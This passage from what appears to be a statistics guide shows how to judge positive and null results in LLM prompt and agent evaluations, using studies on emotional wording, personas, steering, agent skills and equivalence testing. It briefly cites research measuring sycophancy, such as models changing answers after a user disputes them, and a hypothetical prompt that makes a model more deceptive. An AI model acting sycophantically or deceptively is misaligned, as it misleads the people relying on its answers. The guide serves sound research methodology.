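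Joshi and colleagues conclude that the original claim of 8% to 115% does not hold, and say that it rested on 13 to 20 items. That count is wrong for most tasks. The appendix to the 2023 paper lists 100 test items for nearly every task and 15 to 25 for only a few. Selection and the use of relative percentages were larger problems than the number of items.

The new study shows that, on average, emotional wording gives recent models little or no benefit on this kind of question. It can't show what happened with the models of 2023. The models it tested already answered 88.9% of questions correctly with neutral wording, so a relative gain of 115% was impossible.

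### Where other studies of emotional wording disagree

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that rudeness improved GPT-4o's accuracy on 50 multiple-choice questions from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, a gap of two questions. The p-values were tiny because the t-tests compared scores from ten complete runs and did not account for the choice of questions.

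In a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test on the same 50 questions, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points. On 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects, it was 0.2 points. On the original questions, very polite prompts scored 1.4 points lower than neutral ones in the first study (p = 0.002) but 1.8 points higher in the second (p = 0.023). Both differences were significant by the same kind of test, which suggests that something other than politeness had changed, perhaps the model.

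On the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, very rude prompts scored 8 points higher than neutral ones on the 50 questions but 3.9 points lower on the 570. Some effects in the larger set were still too big to dismiss. Extreme flattery lowered this model's accuracy by 10 points, and threats lowered GPT-5-nano's, another small model, by 11. The Flash Lite analysis corrected for multiple tests and compared answers question by question, so the finding doesn't depend on counting repeated runs as separate questions.

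These large drops differ from the nearly flat results in *Sticks and Stones*. The models were smaller and had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which may have made them easier to distract. The flattering and threatening prefixes were also the longest, so the drops could be due to the extra text as much as the emotion. The direction of the effect also varies. Dobariya and Kumar found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 1.3 points better when threatened, while *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found higher accuracy with neutral or very polite wording than with very rude wording in 27 of 36 comparisons.

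*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences expressing six emotions on three models and six benchmarks. Adding the same sentence to every question usually changed accuracy very little, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. A small program trained to choose an emotion for each question gave more reliable gains. It was trained and tested on separate questions, so its score doesn't benefit from picking the best prompts after seeing their results, as EmotionPrompt's did.

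Evidence in favour of encouragement is weaker. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, conclude that positive emotions make GPT-4o mini more accurate. They ran no significance tests, and the largest gain was 2 points, from 91% to 93%. Baseline accuracy without emotional text varied by more than this, from 89% to 93% across the comparisons.

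A registered experiment in Zurich did find a benefit, but for a different outcome. In *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), people asked GPT-4o for a public statement from a toy company, then asked it twice to improve the text. Raters who didn't know the condition scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.70 when people praised the model, 3.53 when they expressed anger and 2.84 when they stayed neutral.

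This doesn't contradict the null results on accuracy, because revising a text is a different kind of work. But the main result comes from one writing task, and people wrote their own messages, so those who gave praise may also have asked for different changes. Bernays and colleagues had planned for at least 148 participants but analysed 131, after excluding 64 who hadn't asked for the statement as instructed. The finding justifies a test with many writing tasks and fixed messages, though the effect may well be smaller there.

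### Pilot effects that shrink

Researchers usually follow up a pilot because its result looks large, and chance has often inflated that result. A bigger study then tends to find a smaller effect, even if nobody made a mistake.

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) tried to make models write more empathetic replies by steering them, which means adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 7. In a pilot with eight prompts, steering one Llama model appeared to raise the score by 1.38 points. With 50 prompts, the rise was 0.62 points (interval −0.04 to 1.26, p = 0.107).

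The study's threshold for a shift that matters in practice is one point. The pilot estimate was above this threshold and the later estimate was below it, although the later interval includes values on both sides. If scores varied as much in the pilot as they did later, the standard error with eight prompts was about 0.83 points. In that case, the pilot estimate was only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and chance could easily explain the 0.76-point fall between the two estimates.

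A second effect shrank with more prompts but remained significant. Removing an empathy-related pattern from a Gemma model lowered the judge's score by 0.53 points with 15 prompts and by 0.40 with 50 (interval −0.51 to −0.30). The cause of the drop was still unclear. Replies had become about a third shorter, and after adjusting for length the drop was 0.13 points and no longer significant, but a separate classifier that was less sensitive to length still found a drop. Jisun reports the result from the largest sample throughout, which is good practice because a reader who saw only the pilots would have expected much stronger effects.

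### Many comparisons

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. A study that tests five outcomes on each of three prompts involves 15 tests. If the tests are independent and there is no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

In the Wharton business school report *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a model a persona makes it more accurate. They told six models that they were, for example, a world-class physics expert or a young child. One benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They asked each question 25 times for each combination of model and prompt.

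On GPQA, only one persona significantly improved any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 percentage points higher as a "young child who thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up" (p = 0.005). Testing the three low-knowledge personas on six models took 18 tests alone, not counting the expert personas. If none of these three personas had an effect on any model, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.005 would be about 9%.

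The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 18 tests the limit is 0.0028, so the young-child result is not significant after correction. Basil and colleagues call the result a quirk of the model, but chance is at least as good an explanation. The interval, from 2.9 to 16.4 points, implies that a gain had to be nearly 7 points to be significant even at 0.05. A threshold that high favours overestimates, so even a real effect would probably be smaller than 9.8 points.

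Related tests can produce several false positives together. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, five expert personas significantly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance. These five results are not independent, because each compares a similar prompt with the same baseline on the same questions. If those questions happened to suit expert prompts, or the baseline did unusually badly, all five personas would look better. The effect is worth testing again on new questions, especially since Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains.

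Correcting for many tests controls false positives, but in a small study it also reduces power and makes significant estimates more exaggerated. If the team ran 15 tests on its 20 tasks, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0033. The power to detect the 5-point effect would fall from 29% to about 6%, and the average significant estimate would rise to about 12 points. A small team therefore does better to register one main comparison and label the others exploratory.

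### Checks on a positive result

A reader can make most of the necessary checks with a calculator and the published methods.

| Check | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Compare the estimate with twice its standard error | The estimate is only just large enough to be significant, and a smaller effect seems more plausible |
| Find out what the sample size counts | It counts runs or answers instead of tasks |
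| Convert percentage gains into points | The baseline is close to zero |
| Count the prompts, models, outcomes and scoring rules tried | Only the winner appears, or the report gives no count |
| Find out which tasks the team used to choose the winning prompt | They are the same tasks that produced the reported score |
| Compare the report with the registered plan | The test or main outcome has changed without explanation |

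A result with none of these problems may be enough for a decision that is easy to reverse. If the new prompt costs nothing extra and can't do much harm, the team can adopt it at a probability of 66% and watch how it performs.

A positive result needs replication when it came from a search or an exploratory analysis, or when a wrong decision would have serious consequences. A finding from a low-powered study also needs replication before anyone presents it as a general fact about language models. The replication should use new tasks and keep the prompts, scoring and analysis fixed.

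The team should base the replication's size on the smallest effect that matters to it. If that effect is 5 points, the replication needs about 80 tasks. If a replication of that size also finds a significant effect, the probability that the effect is real rises from 66% to 97%. Even if the first result came from an undisclosed search, the probability rises from 40% to 91%, because the replication has its own 5% false-positive rate.

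The replication also gives a better estimate of the effect's size. If the team commits to publishing the replication whatever the result, nobody has selected its estimate for being large. The team should report this estimate separately from the first one, since averaging the two would bring back part of the first study's exaggeration.

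## Judging a null or below-threshold result

Suppose the team's 20 tasks give a mean difference of only 2 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to 9.4 points and a p-value of 0.58. Under the registered rule, the team keeps the old prompt, but the result doesn't establish whether the new prompt works.

Reports of such results often confuse three findings. "We detected no effect" is true whenever p is above 0.05. These data don't support "The new prompt's effect is smaller than our 5-point threshold", because the interval extends to 9.4. "The result is inconclusive" is the right summary, since the data are compatible with no effect, a worthwhile improvement or a decline of 5 points.

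### Comparing the interval with zero and the threshold

The position of the confidence interval shows which finding applies. The table uses a threshold of 5 points in either direction.

| Position of the 95% interval | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above +5 | 6 to 14 | An improvement larger than the threshold |
| Above zero, with +5 inside it | 0.5 to 7.5 | An improvement that may or may not reach the threshold |
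| Above zero and below +5 | 1 to 4 | A real improvement, but too small to matter |
| Includes zero, between −5 and +5 | −3 to 4 | No effect detected, and any effect is too small to matter |
| Includes zero, below +5 but extends past −5 | −10.4 to 4.4 | No worthwhile improvement, but possibly a harmful effect |
| Includes zero and +5 | −5.4 to 9.4 | Inconclusive |

Intervals entirely below zero give the same verdicts as the first three rows, with "decline" in place of "improvement".

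The second row often causes confusion. If the team ran 80 tasks and observed a 4-point gain, the confidence interval would be 0.5 to 7.5 points. The result is significant, but the estimate is below the 5-point threshold, so the registered rule rejects the new prompt. This doesn't show that the true effect is below the threshold, since it could still be 7 points.

The invented study's interval is about 15 points wide, so it can't fit between −5 and +5. A 20-task study with this much variation therefore can't show that an effect is too small to matter, and the team can work this out before the first run. It can sometimes rule out a worthwhile improvement, which is enough to justify keeping the old prompt. This happens in the fifth row, where the observed difference is −3.

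### How much a null should lower expectations

Of the 400 prompts in the previous section, 100 really improve scores by 5 points. A 20-task study of each prompt, with 29% power (27% with the t-test), misses 71 of those 100 and gives a non-significant result for 285 of the 300 useless prompts.

| Study | Effective prompts missed | Useless prompts with a null result | Probability of a real effect after a null |
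|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks (29% power) | 71 | 285 | 20% |
| About 80 tasks (80% power) | 20 | 285 | 7% |

The null from 20 tasks only lowers the probability from 25% to 20%. Overinterpreting it is riskier when the effect would be harmful. A safety team that is 60% confident that a new prompt makes a model more deceptive should still be about 53% confident after such a null.

These figures use only the fact that the result was non-significant, but the estimate contains more information. If the true effect is either 0 or 5 points, an observed 2 points lowers the 25% to about 21%, and an observed −3 lowers it to about 4%. An observed 5 points, with p = 0.17, raises it to about 48%, so a non-significant result can be evidence for an effect.

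A **Bayes factor** compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. An observed difference of 2 points is 1.2 times as probable if the true effect is 0 as if it is 5, and a Bayes factor of 1.2 is very weak evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of two possible confounds in a sycophancy benchmark, reports a Bayes factor of 11.9 in favour of no effect in a comparison with 196 items. It reports 2.6 in another comparison, with 39 items, and calls that result inconclusive. A Bayes factor depends on which effects the researchers consider possible, so a team that uses one should register that choice too.

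### Equivalence tests

A team can use an **equivalence test** to show that an effect is too small to matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. For a threshold of 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of +5 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out −5 or less. If both are significant at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the effect lies between −5 and +5.

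This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval fits between the two bounds. A 95% interval would be stricter than necessary. A true effect outside the bounds can lie on only one side of them, so with a 90% interval the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is already at most 5%.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) provides an example of an equivalence test. Groups of three people and a computer-controlled player, labelled as either human or AI, decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, with a 90% interval from −3.75 to 2.95. The result passed the test because this interval fell within the equivalence bounds of ±5 tokens, with one-sided p-values of 0.012 and 0.004.

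Two details weaken this conclusion. Mutzner and colleagues disclose that they hadn't pre-registered the bound, and the result would have failed with a bound of ±3 tokens. Their model also has no term for the group, although people in the same group influence each other. If the correlation within groups were 0.5, the interval would extend to about −5.1 and the result would narrowly fail.

If the true effect is exactly zero, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

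n = (1.645 + 1.28)² / bound² = 8.56 / bound²,

with the bound in units of d_z. The second number is 1.28 instead of the usual 0.84 because both tests have to succeed, so each may fail only 10% of the time.

| Bound (d_z) | Bound in the invented study | Tasks to show equivalence | Tasks to detect an effect of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.3 points | 54 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 points | 96 | 88 |
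| 0.2 | 3.2 points | 215 | 197 |

With a 5-point threshold, a study needs about 86 tasks to have a good chance of a clear result if the true effect is either 0 or 5 points. Effects in between take more tasks. For example, if the new prompt's true improvement is 2 points, showing that it is below 5 takes about 170 tasks. A team that only wants to rule out a worthwhile improvement, and doesn't mind missing a decline, can run just one of the two tests, which takes about 62 tasks if the true effect is zero.

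With 20 tasks, even an observed difference of zero gives a 90% interval from −6.1 to 6.1 points. The study could pass only if the observed standard deviation happened to be below about 13 points.

Both the conclusion and the number of tasks needed depend on the bound. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a bound of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reports results for 5 and 7 points. A 3-point bound would require almost 240 tasks at the invented study's level of variation.

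When an equivalence bound is loose, equivalence is easy to show and means little. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether models can predict the winners of real A/B tests of web pages. The study comes from Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. On 159 tests, the cheaper of two models scored 0.214 and the more expensive one 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the real outcomes and 1 is perfect agreement. Dooskin calls the models equivalent because the interval for the difference, from −0.152 to 0.076, falls within a pre-declared bound of ±0.20. However, that bound is almost as large as the cheaper model's score, so a model with practically no skill could have counted as its equal. The data do support the narrower claim that the more expensive model is unlikely to be much better.

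Some researchers report the tightest bound their data would satisfy instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does this with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same for its pre-registered nulls but interprets them more cautiously, calling the results "exclusion bounds", which show how large an effect the data rule out, without claiming equivalence. In one replication, the bound was so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive rather than null.

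A small team without a registered threshold can report a null result well by giving the confidence interval. For the observed difference of 2 points, the 90% interval is −4.1 to 8.1, so the data rule out effects of more than about 8 points in either direction. Readers can then decide whether 8 points is small enough to ignore.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

Post-hoc power, also called "achieved" power, is the power a study would have had if the observed effect were the true one. Calculating it after a null result adds nothing, because in a given design it depends only on the p-value.

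| Observed difference | p (normal approximation) | Power calculated from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.57 | 9% |
| 5 points | 0.16 | 29% |
| 6.9 points | 0.05 | 50% |
| 9.9 points | 0.005 | 80% |

Power calculated from the observed effect is always about 50% or less when the result is non-significant, so any null could be reported as possibly due to low power, even one from a million tasks. Among null results, higher calculated power means a lower p-value and so stronger evidence against a zero effect, yet readers tend to trust a null more when the stated power is high.

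In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) studied whether models call more hotel reviews truthful after a user disputes their first answer. The appendix reports an achieved power above 0.99 for the main comparison. This adds no information, because the result was 5.7 standard errors from zero and any result that far from zero gives a power above 0.99. Jittham also calculates that detecting an h of 0.20 would take about 393 reviews per group, which is useful because the calculation starts from a chosen effect.

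Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, decline to report post-hoc power, citing Hoenig and Heisey (2001). Their participants played companies racing to develop a technology, and could move faster by accepting a risk of losing everything. The pre-registered comparison was between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. People chose the unsafe option about equally often in both conditions (d = −0.03, p = 0.84), and the paper concludes that any true effect is small.

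A confidence interval shows which effect sizes the data rule out. With 105 and 136 participants, it runs from about −0.28 to 0.23, so the experiment rules out effects of 0.3 but not of 0.2. The real uncertainty may be somewhat larger because participants played in pairs and reacted to each other.

The relevant power for interpreting a null result is the power to detect an effect of the threshold size, which the team calculates when it plans the study. Once the data are in, the interval around the estimated effect gives more information than the power calculation.

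### Null controls in a study of faulty tools

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied agents whose tools return wrong data in the right format, such as a negative price. Their software detects many of these faults and adds a warning that lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, it raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%.

The researchers then varied parts of the warning to find out which mattered. Most of these control studies used 57 tasks on each of two models, or 114 pairs of runs. The last column of the table applies a 10-point bound to the published 95% intervals.

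| Comparison | Difference in completion (points) | 95% interval | Stated minimum detectable effect | Within ±10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning or general warning | −2.6 | −11.4 to 6.1 | 18 | No |
| Checking every result or no extra checks | +2.6 | −2.6 to 7.9 | 19 | Yes |
| Monitor on or off, with no faults | 0.0 | −5.3 to 5.3 | 17 | Yes |
| Warning at the fault or later | +0.9 | −4.4 to 6.1 | 18 | Yes |
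| Warning without the tool list or no warning | +0.9 | −6.1 to 7.9 | 18 | Yes |
| Monitor on or off, with wrong payment totals (50 shop tasks) | 0.0 | −16 to 16 | 23 | No |

Panthi and Abdelfattah are right that, without a registered bound, these nulls do not show equivalence. But their minimum detectable effects understate the precision of the data. When no faults were present, only 10 of the 114 pairs had different outcomes, and the interval of ±5.3 points corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5 points, not their 17. Their simulation probably used a higher rate of differing outcomes.

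With a registered 10-point bound, four of the six nulls would have counted as findings that the effect was too small to matter. One reason to choose 10 is that restoring the tool list to the warning raised completion by 11.4 points (interval 2.6 to 20.2), so a feature with an effect below 10 points would matter less than the observed gain from the list. With a 5-point bound, none of the six would have passed, although the comparison without faults would have missed only narrowly. These verdicts are illustrative, not confirmatory, because anyone choosing a bound now has seen the results.

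The arm that was supposed to check every result made only 19 checks, so its null result hardly tests the idea. In the runs without faults, the result was null because the monitor rescued five tasks and caused five others to fail. An operator whose tasks involve payments might still object to those failures.

### Skills labelled "ineffective"

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public agent skills. They wrote ten programming tasks for each skill and ran each task with and without the skill on four combinations of agent software and model. They labelled a skill Golden if it significantly raised the share of tests passed (4 skills), Harmful if it significantly lowered that share (2), and Ineffective otherwise (92).

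The paper defines "Ineffective" to mean that no effect was detected with ten tasks. But the word suggests that there is no effect, and the averages show why that is misleading.

| Skill | Average change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| viper-configuration | +17.7 points | Golden |
| vitest-unit-testing | +10.1 points | Ineffective |
| pandas-dataframe-patterns | +8.2 points | Ineffective |
| fastapi-patterns | +3.2 points | Golden |
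| samber-lo-functional | 0.0 points | Ineffective |

A skill's label depends on how consistent the changes are as well as their size, so a skill that gained 3 points is Golden, while one that gained 10 points has the same label as a skill that changed nothing. Most of the gain for vitest-unit-testing came from one combination of agent and model, where scores rose by 41 points.

With ten tasks, 80% power requires a d_z of about 1.0, meaning an average gain as large as the standard deviation of the task-level differences. The limit is more severe for the separate labels the study gives each skill in each combination. The test calculates how often an average this large would occur if the sign of each difference were random, so tasks with no difference contribute nothing. Like the exact McNemar test, it needs at least six non-zero differences to reach significance. In 69% of all pairs, both runs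 got the same score. That leaves about three non-zero differences per skill and combination, so most of these labels could probably only have been Ineffective.

The six significant overall labels are not much more reliable, because 98 tests at the 5% level would give about five significant results even if no skill had any effect. The largest effects look real, since viper-configuration helped in all four combinations and asyncio-patterns lowered scores by 16 to 19 points in each. The smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

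If Han and colleagues had registered a 5-point threshold along with the significance test, only viper-configuration would have counted as a worthwhile improvement. The other three Golden skills gained less than 5 points on average. Six Ineffective skills gained more than 5 points, and their results would have been inconclusive. For the rest, an interval for each skill would show which effects are too small to matter and which can't be judged from ten tasks.

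The study's evidence is much stronger for skills as a group than for any single skill. The average pass rate rose by only 0.3 points, from 76.6% to 76.9%. The 98 average changes have a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, so the interval for their mean is about −0.5 to 1.2 points. This supports the claim that public skills like these give little benefit on average, but it isn't a reason to uninstall any particular one. Han and colleagues plan to add repeats and more tasks per skill to increase statistical power.

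### A "modest" gain that may be zero

*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo et al., 2026) compared two ways of organising the same skill. One puts all the instructions in a single file, and the other has a short main file that points to supporting files, which the agent opens when it needs them. The study ran each of 82 tasks five times per arm. The pass rate was 42.0% (172 of 410 runs) with the single file and 46.1% (189 of 410) with the supporting files.

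The paper calls this gain of 4.1 points "positive but modest". The 95% interval is ±6.0 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. With the supporting files, scores rose on 23 tasks, fell on 15 and stayed the same on 44. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 38 tasks that changed would occur about 26% of the time (sign test, p ≈ 0.26). "Modest" describes the estimate, but it wrongly suggests that the researchers established a small gain.

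If the registered threshold had been 5 points, the verdict would have been inconclusive, because the interval includes both 0 and 5. With a bound of 10 points, the 90% interval of about −1 to 9 would have shown that any effect was smaller than 10 points. The minimum detectable effect was about 8.5 points, and detecting a true gain of 4.1 points would take roughly 350 tasks.

The claim that the supporting files save time depends largely on the same 17 extra passes. Total running time per pass fell by 11%, from 20.1 to 17.8 minutes, mostly because the total was divided by more passes. The average run was only about 3% shorter.

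The evidence that the new layout changed the agent's behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it changed pass rates. With the new layout, the agent opened an average of 3.85 skill files per run instead of 1.18, and used helper scripts in 118 runs instead of 3. Since the agent clearly worked differently, the uncertainty about pass rates isn't due to the layout having no effect on behaviour.

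### Reporting an inconclusive result

A team can commit to careful wording before it sees the data. The registration for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares compressed models with the originals, includes the commitment "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". Dooskin registered "inconclusive" as a possible verdict for a follow-up test known to be too small, and defined it as a result that "upgrades nothing, refutes nothing".

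That follow-up test shows why the label can be more accurate than the interval. "Inconclusive" was the right verdict, although the interval, taken literally, ruled out any skill. The model made 33 confident predictions and scored −0.10 on them, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.00. The old page had won in only two of the 33 cases, and the model got both wrong. Dooskin calculated the interval by resampling all 109 tests in the follow-up and keeping only the confident predictions each time, so no sample could contain a correct confident prediction of a win for the old page. The upper limit therefore could not be above zero.

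For the invented study, a full report of the 2-point result could read as follows:

> Prompt B scored 2.0 points higher than prompt A on 20 tasks (95% interval −5.4 to 9.4, p = 0.58). This result is inconclusive because the interval includes no effect, improvements above our registered threshold of 5 points, and a decline of 5 points. We knew when we planned the study that its t-test had only 27% power to detect a 5-point effect. We are keeping prompt A because prompt B did not meet our registered rule, but we have not shown that the two prompts perform equally well.

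If there is room for only one sentence, the interval should stay in it:

> We could not tell whether prompt B helps: the estimated effect was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to 9.4.

If the team had run 90 tasks and observed 0.5 points, with the same standard deviation, it could make a stronger statement:

> We detected no effect, and an equivalence test showed that any difference between the prompts is smaller than our registered threshold of 5 points (90% interval −2.3 to 3.3).
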